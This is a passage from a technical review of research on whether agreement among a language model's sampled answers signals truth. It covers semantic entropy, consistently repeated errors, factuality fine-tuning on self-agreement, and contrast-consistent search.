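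They also adapted the method to paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people, which contained 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. They then measured the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

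### Later tests

On the same five question sets, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports semantic entropy scores from 0.72 to 0.84, averaging 0.789, almost exactly the original figure. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested two small models on 200 TriviaQA questions each. Semantic entropy scored 0.892 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.691 on Llama-3.2-3B, but the second estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.86. Word overlap between samples, which takes much less computation, scored 0.873 and 0.836. For short answers, grouping by meaning may therefore add little to a simpler measure of agreement.

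The SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues shows that agreement also tracks truth in more capable models. When Gemini 3 Pro withheld its inconsistent answers, the share of its given answers that were right rose from about 72% to 87%.

Other tests found almost no signal. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) ran SelfCheckGPT on twelve models with up to 72 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.539 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, and 0.557 on HaluBench, which covers several fields. The TruthfulQA result is partly due to the test's design, because SelfCheckGPT had to judge true and false answers written in advance instead of text the model had produced.

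Semantic entropy does badly on TruthfulQA. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) sampled five answers per question and found an average entropy of 0.060 when the model was right and 0.115 when it was wrong, for an AUROC of 0.58. If one answer in five differs from the rest, the entropy computed from answer counts is about 0.50, so the model's answers were nearly unanimous on average even when it was wrong. The paper attributes this to models learning common misconceptions from people and asserting them confidently.

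*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found a similar contrast when it varied the prompt instead of the random draw. Most errors on TruthfulQA persisted across prompts, while errors on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, were much more random, which suggests guessing. A detector's score therefore depends heavily on why the model is wrong. Agreement will look like a good guide to truth on a test made up mainly of obscure facts, but useless on one made up mainly of myths.

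Post-training may matter too. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models, which have only been pretrained, and 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones. Instruction tuning doesn't always lower AUROC that far, since Farquhar and colleagues got 0.790 on models that were also instruction-tuned. A good result on one model therefore may not hold for another.

### Errors that every sample repeats

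Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, classify a model's wrong answers by whether the model repeats them when sampled again. They first record the model's greedy answer, which it produces by always picking the most probable next word. If that answer is wrong, they draw 15 random samples. They call the error self-consistent if all 16 answers have the same meaning, and inconsistent otherwise.

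In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. A larger model therefore makes fewer mistakes, but a check for agreement misses a greater share of them.

Tan and colleagues then measured how well semantic entropy separates each kind of error from correct answers. Across four models and both question sets, the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones.

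The low scores follow almost directly from the definition. If every sample gives the same wrong answer, the semantic entropy is zero, so a correct answer can at best tie with it. If 90% of correct answers are also unanimous, the AUROC is half of 90%, or 0.45, which is worse than chance because the other 10% have higher entropy than the errors. A few of the scores that Tan and colleagues report are slightly above 0.5 because they drew fresh samples for the detector. Drawing more samples doesn't help if the model gives the wrong answer nearly all the time.

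Estimates of how common these errors are vary widely. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) asked three models questions about financial reports and sampled eight answers to each question. On the FinQA question set, Qwen3-8B gave the same wrong answer all eight times on 19% of questions, compared with 14% for Gemma-2-9B and 5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B was the most accurate of the three, with 69.9% of its answers right, but nearly two thirds of its errors were unanimous, compared with about one in eight for Llama-3.1-8B, the least accurate. On an easier question set, all three models were unanimously wrong on 4–7% of questions.

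*The Alignment Paradox* looked only at errors that instruction-tuned models made with high confidence. In 68.4% of these cases, ten further samples reproduced the same invented name.

All of these figures depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words. At temperatures below 1, likely words become more likely, so samples agree more. Tan and colleagues used 0.5, and the other two papers used 0.7. Some of the unanimous errors would probably not be unanimous at a temperature of 1.

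A second model can reveal some self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But models' errors can overlap more, as in the study of Colombian law, where they usually chose the same wrong option. Using a second model also measures agreement between models rather than a model's agreement with itself.

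Longer texts create another kind of consistent error, because a model has to fit each new sentence to what it has already written. If it wrongly writes that a chemist grew up in Lyon, it may then confidently name her school there. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this in four Qwen3 models by comparing the first false claim in a run with the false claims that immediately followed it. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on the later claims, which outnumbered the first ones by nearly four to one. A detector based on agreement therefore works better on the first false claim than on the more numerous claims that follow from it.

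### Hard questions and reasoning models

Most of the tests above use questions that a model could answer from memory. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) instead analysed 265,000 answers to reasoning problems. The problems came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Students on a graduate course had sampled 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family.

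For each model and prompting method, Ding calculated the rank correlation between the share of samples that gave the most common answer to a question and whether that answer was right. The correlation (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match) was always positive but never strong, ranging from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME and from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA Diamond. One likely reason the GPQA figures are lower is that each question has only three wrong options, which makes wrong answers more likely to agree. Some of the agreement on GPQA also came from the position of the options, since the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29% when Ding shuffled them.

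The largest model, GPT-4.1, agreed with itself most. In 77% of the GPQA results, at least 80% of its samples gave the same answer, but that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The students wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and one prompt. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than GPT-4.1-mini (89% versus 82%), but both answered 48% of the questions correctly. In an exploratory check of three newer Claude models, the largest was similarly overconfident.

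Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, make fewer errors, but the errors are more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without such a chain. Switching the reasoning on or off leaves the parameters unchanged, so differences in training cannot explain the results. If $n$ samples for a question are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong samples match is

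$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Four different wrong answers give 0, two matching pairs give 0.33, and four identical answers give 1. Reasoning raised the average in all ten comparisons (two models on five question sets). For example, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model on the maths set MATH-500. The average also rose when Althoubi compared only questions on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning, so the increase is not just due to reasoning leaving harder questions unsolved.

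Reasoning made errors more similar, which should make voting less useful, but it also cut the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from an average of 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, a vote among eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors, with or without reasoning.

The model's own probabilities were less dependable than the vote. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for an answer suggested it was right when reasoning was off but wrong when reasoning was on. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of model, question set and method for giving confident samples more weight, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote.

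Plain majority voting can also lower accuracy. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Bahuguna in which it did so on 57% of the GPQA Diamond questions for one model and 66% for another. On those questions, as on the one about Brazil's capital, a single sample was more likely to be right than the vote.

### Can a model correct itself?

In self-refinement, a model answers a question, criticises its answer and then rewrites it. This relies on agreement between the answer and the model's own judgment of it. *Self-Refine* (2023), which Liang and colleagues group with self-consistency voting, improved models' outputs this way without any training. However, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that models failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. Both results can hold because a rewrite can make an answer clearer or more complete without correcting its errors.

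Correction also becomes harder as a model gets better. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions, and criticism leads it to abandon 5% of its right answers. It loses four percentage points, so it has to fix a fifth of its wrong answers to get back to 80%. If it starts at 95% and abandons the same share of its right answers, it has to fix 95% of its wrong ones to get back to where it started.

Self-refinement can only work if the model can distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. Tan and colleagues tested this by asking each model whether its answer was true and recording the probability it assigned to "true". For inconsistent errors, this probability had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.85, lower than that of semantic entropy in every comparison. For self-consistent errors, its AUROC was 0.53 to 0.75, higher than that of semantic entropy in seven of eight comparisons. A model's judgment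 can therefore contain some information about truth that its repeated answers do not, but not enough to make the model a reliable critic.

Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026) also compared the two kinds of signal in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*. For one of their models, SelfCheckGPT correctly classified 82% of TriviaQA answers as true or false, while the model's own verdicts were right for 71%. On the multiple-choice set MMLU, the verdicts were slightly better, at 65% against 64%. Mi and colleagues note that models tend to favour their own output when they act as judges, and that a verdict can itself be a hallucination.

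Reasoning models can check and revise their work before answering, and Althoubi's comparison suggests that this helps. But the comparison is weak evidence that a model can correct itself without labels, because developers usually train reasoning models with rewards for correct answers. The remaining errors are also more alike, so a later check has less disagreement to find.

### Is consistency almost correctness?

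Liang and colleagues propose a hypothesis they call "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness". In their view, consistency methods aim to get a model to express consistently what it learned from its training text. If most of that text is true, a consistent answer should usually be true too.

One way to test the hypothesis is to compare a model's accuracy over all its answers with its accuracy when its samples agree. The SimpleQA figures below come from Kalai and colleagues, the FinQA figures from *Confidently Wrong* and the GPQA figures from Ding. Some percentages are calculated from the published results.

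| Model and questions | Agreement required | Right overall | Right when samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, SimpleQA | 2 of 2 | 72% | 87% |
| Grok 4, SimpleQA | 2 of 2 | 51% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, FinQA | 8 of 8 | 60% | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B, FinQA | 8 of 8 | 70% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with written reasoning, GPQA Diamond | at least 80% | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA Diamond | at least 80% | 48% | 52% |

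Agreement is a sign of truth in every row, but in most rows it is far from a guarantee. The increase in accuracy ranges from 4 to 26 percentage points, and it is no larger for models that agree with themselves more often. Qwen3-8B was unanimous on 82% of its FinQA answers and Llama-3.1-8B on only 36%, but a unanimous answer from Llama was more likely to be right.

A question about full stops in Liang and colleagues' survey is a small example of a model largely agreeing with itself and still being wrong. Llama 3 8B mostly gave one wrong answer, 3, when it reasoned in free text, and mostly gave another, 4, when five different procedures were used to choose a single number as the answer (the results were 4, 4, 3, 4 and 4).

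The evidence better supports a weaker version of the hypothesis. Agreement reflects how confident a model is in an answer, and confident answers are more often true on topics where the model learned mostly true things. Those topics include much ordinary factual knowledge, but not popular misconceptions or hard problems on which the model repeats the same faulty reasoning.

### Why a correlation may not survive training

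All of these detection scores come from comparing different questions while the model stays the same. They show that a model is more likely to be right on questions where its samples agree than on questions where they don't. Consistency training instead changes the model so that its samples agree more on the same question. We can't infer from the correlation whether this makes its answers more accurate. The samples may agree because the model has learned the fact, and forcing them to agree when the model is guessing doesn't teach it the fact.

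Ding's results show that accuracy and agreement can change separately. Asking GPT-4.1-mini to write out its reasoning raised the accuracy of its majority answers on GPQA Diamond from 52% to 58%, while average agreement barely changed, from 80% to 79%. In a separate comparison, GPT-4.1 had higher agreement than GPT-4.1-mini (89% against 82%) but slightly lower accuracy (48% against 52%). Under each condition, though, the majority answer was more likely to be correct on questions with more agreement. Neither comparison involved training on agreement, so the effect of such training has to be measured directly.

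## Training on agreement among sampled answers to factual questions

A model asked for a biography can choose which facts to include, such as the person's birthplace, teachers or prizes, but a model asked for Brazil's capital has no such choice. Training on long answers can therefore use agreement as the detection tests did, to compare different facts. It can make the model write more about the facts on which its answers already agree, rather than repeat one answer when it is guessing.

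### From sampled texts to preference pairs

*Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method of this kind that needs prompts but no reference texts. A model first writes several texts for each prompt. In the paper's experiments, Llama-1-7B, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, wrote ten short biographies of each of 288 well-known people. It also answered six questions about each of 150 medical conditions, writing six answers to each question.

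GPT-3.5 then splits each text into single claims and turns each claim into a question. The question needs to be specific. "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could be about a sport, so a model that can correctly name his instrument might still give different answers. "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" avoids this ambiguity.

Next, Llama-1-7B answers each question 20 times, and a program groups the answers that contain the same words, ignoring common ones such as "the". If the groups contain shares $p_1,\dots,p_k$ of the answers, the claim's score is one of these two numbers:

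$$\text{maximum confidence}=\max_i p_i\qquad\qquad\text{expected confidence}=\sum_i p_i^2$$

For example, if 14 answers give Ma's birth year as 1955 and six give 1953, the maximum confidence is 0.7 and the expected confidence is 0.58. The expected confidence is the chance that two randomly drawn answers match. If the model is well calibrated, it is also the chance that one randomly drawn answer is right.

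The program averages the scores of all the claims in a text. It then compares every pair of texts written for the same prompt and marks the one with the higher average as preferred. Ten biographies of one person make 45 pairs, so 288 people yield up to 12,960 pairs. Direct preference optimisation trains the model on these pairs.

The program never compares the claim in the text with the 20 answers. A biography that gives Ma's birth year as 1953 gets the same score for that claim as one that gives 1955, so the ranking favours neither year. But if all 20 answers agree on his instrument, the ranking favours a biography that mentions the instrument over one that mentions the birth year. The method mainly affects which topics the model writes about and does little to correct what it says about them. It also does not guard against a false claim that the model repeats in all 20 answers.

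### Results on Llama models

Tian and colleagues tested the trained models' answers about 125 people and 100 medical conditions that were not in the training set. They used GPT-3.5 to extract the claims from each answer and a small fact-checking model to compare those claims with Wikipedia. For comparison, they also trained models on pairs ranked by the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. The table gives the average number of true and false claims per answer, with maximum confidence as the agreement score.

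| Model and task | Before (true / false) | Trained on agreement (true / false) | Trained on Wikipedia checks (true / false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.5 / 6.5 | 9.7 / 2.4 | 14.5 / 3.7 |
| Llama-1, medical | 10.0 / 6.9 | 11.5 / 5.6 | 12.6 / 4.2 |
| Llama-2, biographies | 13.5 / 6.5 | 11.7 / 3.5 | 19.3 / 2.8 |
| Llama-2, medical | 10.7 / 6.2 | 12.9 / 5.3 | 13.3 / 3.0 |
| Llama-2-Chat, biographies | 21.4 / 6.3 | 19.1 / 5.0 | 20.0 / 4.4 |
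| Llama-2-Chat, medical | 9.6 / 6.7 | 12.6 / 7.2 | 11.9 / 6.2 |

For Llama-1 and Llama-2, the "before" model had already been trained on all the sampled texts without ranking. The improvement therefore comes from the ranking, not from retraining on sampled text. Africa and Mani suspected that such retraining caused most of the effects in their own experiments.

On biographies, training on agreement cut false claims by 63% for Llama-1 and 46% for Llama-2, but it also cut true claims by 28% and 13%, respectively. On medical questions, both models made more true claims and fewer false ones. Llama-2-Chat, which had already been trained on human preferences, improved less, and its false medical claims increased.

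Scored as true claims minus false ones, Llama-1's biographies barely improved after training on agreement, from 7.0 to 7.3, while Llama-2's rose from 7.0 to 8.2. Training on checks against Wikipedia instead raised the scores to 10.8 and 16.6. Agreement was therefore a useful signal in this experiment, but much weaker than an outside reference.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. In an earlier version of *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), training on agreement raised the accuracy of Llama-2's biographies by 14.5 percentage points on a test set of 59 people. In the published version, with a test set of 125 people, the gain was 9.6 points. Human raters in the earlier version found a large improvement in Llama-1 after training on Wikipedia checks, but they did not rate the model trained on agreement.

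Llama-1 and Llama-2 date from 2023 and are far weaker than current models, so the exact figures now matter less than whether the method works elsewhere. The first attempt to repeat it had poor results.

### Asking the model for a verdict

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, trained the same two Llama models on agreement and tested them on another set of biographies. True and false claims both increased, so accuracy barely changed. The researchers suggest that the method did worse here because they used far fewer training prompts.

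For their own method, they ask the model whether each claim is true and use the probability of "true" as the claim's score, instead of counting repeated answers. GPT-3.5 still extracts the claims and writes the questions, and the model is still trained with direct preference optimisation.

They also tested a version in which the model first learns to judge claims better. The model sampled several answers to each of about 82,000 prompts from Wikipedia and BIG-bench, a large collection of test questions. A program marked each answer true or false by comparing it with the correct answer, and the model trained on these labels. The table shows the average number of true and false claims per biography.

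| Training signal | Llama-1-7B (true / false) | Llama-2-7B (true / false) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 / 16.9 | 8.8 / 12.7 |
| Agreement among answers | 11.0 / 21.3 | 12.6 / 16.2 |
| The model's own verdicts | 6.2 / 13.2 | 8.5 / 11.2 |
| Verdicts after training on correct answers | 8.5 / 13.5 | 12.1 / 14.4 |

When no labels were used, training on verdicts reduced Llama-1's true claims by 19% and its false claims by 22%, so the model mostly wrote less. The benchmark's accuracy score rose by 0.6 percentage points for Llama-1 and 2.2 for Llama-2. With a judge trained on correct answers, the gains were 7.6 and 6.0 points. Most of the improvement therefore depended on labels, although the paper describes the method as needing no human annotations of factuality.

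Verdicts work better on some other tasks. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, had models judge the reasoning behind an answer, out of concern that a majority of samples can reach the right answer through false statements. In one example, a model correctly answers that frozen water is at 0°C, but only by treating all the other options, including 32°C, as boiling points. Training on that reasoning could lead the model to answer that water boils at 32°C.

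The method samples five answers to each question and trains the model to prefer those whose reasoning it rates most likely to be correct. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 84.5% to 87.5%. On the harder GPQA questions, its accuracy rose from 32.4% to 35.5%. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 89.1% to 92.2% on ARC-Challenge and from 30.6% to 37.5% on GPQA. The models had to choose an option every time, so they could not have reduced their errors by leaving questions unanswered.

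Jang and colleagues also rewarded Llama-3.1-8B for correct answers on ARC-Challenge. It reached 87.4% accuracy, about the same as after training on its own verdicts, though the comparison is rough because the two versions trained on different sets of questions. A stronger model judged the reasoning correct in 81.5% of answers after training on verdicts and 73.6% after training on correct answers. Rewarding only the final answer had taught the model to discuss every option, and it often made mistakes about the incorrect options.

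However, the verdicts became less reliable. On ARC-Challenge, the model's average confidence in its reasoning rose from 0.84 to 0.95, but the share of correct reasoning rose only from 79.2% to 81.5%.

### Majority votes and confidence as rewards

Jang and colleagues also trained models to prefer majority answers. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 84.5% to 86.0% on ARC-Challenge and from 32.4% to 33.7% on GPQA. A majority vote among eight samples from the original model scored slightly higher, at 86.6% and 34.3%. This fits the capitals example, in which training made one sample about as accurate as a vote but no better. The vote is not a strict limit, however, because the trained Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly higher on GPQA than a vote among samples from the untrained version.

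Zhang and colleagues trained models to prefer their own majority answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. A program grouped each model's answers by meaning and marked those in the largest group as preferred. When Llama-2-7B wrote its own answers after this training, the share that was both true and informative rose from 39.0% to 42.3%, but the share that was false also rose, from 49.6% to 55.6%. Both could rise because TruthfulQA counts a refusal as truthful but uninformative, and the trained model gave fewer uninformative answers. Llama-1's share of false answers fell slightly, from 69.6% to 66.7%.

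On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the same training raised Llama-2's accuracy from 28.9% to 42.5%. A model can therefore get better at recognising true answers while writing more false ones. Agreement among sampled answers is a poor indicator of truth on this test even before training, so the mixed result is unsurprising.

Another option is to reward a model directly for being confident in its own output, as the reinforcement-learning method Intuitor does. An analysis by He and colleagues predicts that such rewards sharpen a model much as majority votes do. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, tested Intuitor on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason by training on another model's outputs.

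On biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 48.7% to 52.7%. Rewarding claims that passed an outside fact-check raised it to 57.6%, so rewarding confidence gave a little under half of that improvement. On LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about many subjects, the share rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. Recall, which scores how many true facts the answers contain, stayed close to 0.40. Intuitor therefore seems to have reduced errors slightly without making the answers less complete, but a judge model preferred the new answers in only about 42% of comparisons.

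None of these experiments rewarded majority answers on SimpleQA, TriviaQA or PopQA, three sets of short factual questions. These questions would make a fairer test than TruthfulQA because more of the errors on them are probably guesses that vary between samples. For comparison, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used labels to train the small model Qwen3-4B. They rewarded it for correct answers and, to a lesser extent, for admitting that it didn't know. On TriviaQA, wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% and correct answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. On SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0% because the model learned to decline questions, while correct answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%.

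### Checking claims against internal states

A model's activations, the numbers its layers compute, may contain information about truth that its answers do not. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman, Ravichander and colleagues (2025) used a probe, a small classifier that predicts from these activations whether a claim is true.

In this method, the model writes ten texts for each prompt, and a language model splits them into claims. The probe removes the claims it predicts are false, and another language model combines the rest into a new text. The original model then trains on the new texts. If the probe removes every claim, the model trains on a refusal such as "I'm sorry, I don't know much about [person]."

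Newman and colleagues compared the probe with a filter that checks claims against Wikipedia. They tested three models with about 7 billion parameters on biographies, plots of books and films, and medical terms. Training with the probe gave higher accuracy in all nine combinations of model and topic, by 0.1 to 7.9 percentage points. For example, Mistral-7B's biographies were 76.6% accurate after training with the probe and 69.5% after training with the Wikipedia filter. Training on text taken from Wikipedia gave 54.9%.

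These results are surprising because the texts filtered with Wikipedia contained fewer errors than those filtered with the probe. Newman and colleagues suggest that training on true but unfamiliar facts encourages a model to make claims about things it doesn't know. A label shows whether a claim is true, but not whether the model has learned it. Agreement and other signals from the model itself might therefore be useful even where labels are available.

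However, the probe does rely on labels. It learned to recognise true claims from examples that a fact-checking model had compared with reference documents. These examples covered different people, plots and medical terms from those in the main training set, so the probe could not simply memorise the answers.

### Checking descriptions of images

Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, applied agreement training to models that describe images. They noticed that a model might describe a potted plant that isn't in the picture, but answer "no" when asked whether the picture contains one. Their method turns each claim in a long description into a yes-or-no question for the same model. It ranks descriptions by how often the answers contradict them, then trains the model on this ranking with direct preference optimisation.

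The method depends on the short answers being more accurate than the descriptions. Han and colleagues checked 100 of the short answers by hand for the model LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The model's "no" answers were right 94% of the time about whether an object was present, 80% about attributes such as colour, and 77% about relations between objects. Its "yes" answers were right 97%, 82% and 74% of the time, respectively. These figures are imprecise because each is based on only part of the 100 answers.

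After training, the model's hallucination rate on AMBER, a test of image descriptions, fell from 36.4% to 10.3%. The model also got better at AMBER's yes-or-no questions and scored higher on two general tests of helpfulness, so the improvement probably didn't come only from describing less.

This is one of the largest improvements from agreement training, but it may not carry over to questions that a model has to answer from memory. LLaVA still has the image as input when it answers a short question, so its answer draws on evidence that the description may not reflect. If a model has learned a false birthday, asking it a simpler question provides no such evidence.

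### Outside help in label-free methods

A method can use no labels in its final training step but still depend on them earlier. The table lists each study's main sources of outside help.

| Study and training signal | Outside help |
|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, agreement | GPT-3.5 extracts claims and writes questions; Llama-1 gives the repeated answers even when Llama-2 is the model in training |
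| Zhang and colleagues, verdicts | GPT-3.5 extracts claims and writes questions |
| Zhang and colleagues, improved verdicts | The same, plus correct answers to about 82,000 prompts |
| Jang and colleagues, verdicts on reasoning | No correct answers or stronger model |
| Li and colleagues, confidence | None in the reward, but the starting model had learned from a stronger one |
| Newman and colleagues, probe | Reference documents and a fact-checking model label the probe's training examples |
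| Han and colleagues, yes-or-no answers | None, according to the paper |

Tian and colleagues used Llama-1's answers to train Llama-2, so Llama-2 trained on subjects about which the older model was consistent rather than on agreement with itself. Only the Llama-1 results strictly test self-consistency, and Llama-1's biographies had the smallest net improvement.

GPT-3.5 isn't used to judge whether claims are true, but training improved accuracy less without it. Tian and colleagues also tested a version that replaces GPT-3.5 with an ordinary language-processing program, which picks out names and similar terms in the text, and Llama-1 then fills in each one again 20 times. This version raised the accuracy of Llama-1's biographies from 69.6% to 74.2%, compared with 81.9% with GPT-3.5. On medical questions, it raised accuracy from 60.0% to 60.5%, compared with 66.8% with GPT-3.5.

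GPT-3.5 may have helped only by writing clearer questions, which gave a better measure of agreement, so these figures don't show that it added facts. A current model could probably write such questions itself, and the method would then need no outside help. In the original results, however, most of the improvement required a stronger model.

Researchers may also use labels when they choose between versions of a method. Tian and colleagues compared two ways of extracting facts and two confidence scores by checking the resulting models against Wikipedia. A developer who keeps the best of the four has used labels, even if the training run uses none. For a subject without reference texts, the developer would have to guess which version works best.

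### Fewer errors through fewer claims

The simplest way for a model to make fewer false claims is to make fewer claims. Suppose a biography contains 14 true claims and 6 false ones. Deleting half of each leaves 7 true claims and 3 false ones, which halves the number of errors but leaves the error rate at 30%.

The scores in these methods can reward such deletions. If a text has three claims with confidence scores of 1, 1 and 0.4, its average is 0.8. Removing the uncertain claim raises the average to 1, whether or not that claim is true. Adding a claim raises the average only if the claim's score is above the current average.

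The biographies in Tian and colleagues' study show this effect, but the models lost a larger share of their false claims than of their true ones, so they were not just deleting claims at random.

Accuracy alone can still be misleading, because shorter texts may contain mainly better-known facts. Newman and colleagues measured this effect by removing claims from the training texts at random, and they shortened the texts for each method to the same number of claims. Random removal raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B's biographies from 29.6% to 53.4%, while the probe raised it to 76.6%. About half of the probe's improvement therefore required no information about which claims were true.

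The shorter answers also left out a lot of true information. Before training, Mistral's biographies contained on average about 19 true claims and 44 false ones. After training with the probe, they contained about eight true claims and between two and three false ones. The trained model also declined to answer 29% of the time, up from 1%. Claims that only the probe accepted tended to be less detailed than those that only the Wikipedia filter accepted, so the probe may also select for vaguer statements.

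Training with labels can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded a long answer only if references supported every claim in it, and subtracted a small penalty if it was uninformative. On LongFact, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 89.9% to 97.3%, while the average number of claims fell from 22.6 to 14.7. On average, each answer contained about two fewer false claims and six fewer true ones.

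Shorter answers can still be more informative, though. On the FactScore test of biographies, the same model's claims fell from 16.6 to 8.0 per answer, but accuracy rose from 28.7% to 75.7%, so the number of true claims per answer rose from about 4.8 to 6.1.

To keep the answers from getting shorter, Wang and colleagues tried rewarding the model for making more claims. The answers got longer but were less accurate than with the other rewards. They also tried using a judge model to reward answers that were more informative than the original model's. The number of claims hardly changed, possibly because the judge scored short, accurate answers higher than long ones full of errors.

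Label-free rewards can reduce the amount of information in answers even more. Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with rewards based on its own verdicts. On LongFact, the share of supported claims rose only from 68.5% to 71.8%, while recall fell from 0.61 to 0.23. A judge model preferred the trained model's answers in fewer than 9% of comparisons.

Li and colleagues' own method counters this by rewarding the model for including facts from a checklist. The original model answers each question eight times, and a program builds the checklist from only the claims that Wikipedia supports. A second reward, from a model trained on similarly checked claims, discourages false statements. Together, the two rewards raised recall on LongFact from 0.61 to 0.78 and the share of supported claims from 68.5% to 70.4%.

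Both parts of this method depend on Wikipedia. A checklist of the claims that the original model repeats most often would need no labels and might keep answers from becoming too short. But it would also reward the model for including errors it makes consistently.

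## Training on agreement between related statements and prompts

When a model answers one question many times, training on agreement can only push it towards an answer it already gives. Answers to different questions can also support or contradict each other. Take three statements about mountains:

- Everest is higher than K2.
- K2 is higher than Kangchenjunga.
- Everest is higher than Kangchenjunga.

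All three are true. A model can label them true or false in eight ways. To be consistent, it has to accept the third if it accepts the first two, and reject the third if it rejects the first two, since no two of these mountains have the same height. This rules out two of the eight combinations. The other six match the six possible orders of three mountains, and only one is correct. Five mountains give ten such statements and 1,024 combinations, of which 120 are consistent and one is correct.

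Links between statements can also correct a wrong answer. Suppose the model gives the three statements probabilities of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.4 of being true. It leans towards rejecting the third statement, so a majority-vote reward would teach it to reject it every time. If we treat the three judgments as independent, the most probable combination is true, true, false, with probability 0.40, but it is inconsistent. The most probable consistent combination is all true, with probability 0.27, so the links correct the third answer.

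Links between statements can also spoil a right answer. Suppose a model gives three linked statements probabilities of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 of being true, and is right only about the third. The most probable consistent combination is all false, which makes the third answer wrong too. Links therefore help when the model is surer of its right answers than of its wrong ones. They constrain a model more tightly than repeated samples do, but they still depend on what it has already learned.

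### Contrast-consistent search

The simplest logical relation to use is the one between a statement and its negation. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used it to look for truth in a model's activations. Their method, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels and doesn't change the model. It turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one with the answer "Yes" and one with the answer "No", and records the model's activations on both. It then trains a probe to turn these activations into $p^+$ and $p^-$, the probabilities that the "Yes" text and the "No" text are true.

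The easiest difference to find between the two texts is the word at the end. The program removes it by subtracting the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and doing the same for the "No" texts. The probe then minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over all the questions:

$$\big(p^+ + p^- - 1\big)^2+\min\big(p^+,\,p^-\big)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term penalizes this. It is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1, and zero when they are 1 and 0. Together, the terms push the probe to choose one of the two answers. Swapping true and false throughout leaves the loss unchanged, so someone has to decide separately which end of the scale means "true".

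Burns and colleagues expected this to find truth because truth has consistency properties "that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that arbitrary features satisfy them too. A probe can track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a mountain. If the probe gives $p^+=1$ and $p^-=0$ when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't, both terms of the loss are zero for every question. For ten questions, all 1,024 ways of answering them reach zero loss, so the loss alone can't identify the correct one.

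The feature the probe finds therefore depends on which ones are easy to read from the activations. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argue that it will find the most prominent one, which may not be truth. If each question came with a user's opinion, for example, the probe might learn to detect whether the user said yes.

One response to this objection is to remove distracting features before training the probe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) sorts the pairs of texts into groups with similar activations and normalises each group separately, so that the probe no longer picks up a feature that merely separates the groups. The objection still applies if several features remain after normalisation, because the loss does not favour truth over the others.

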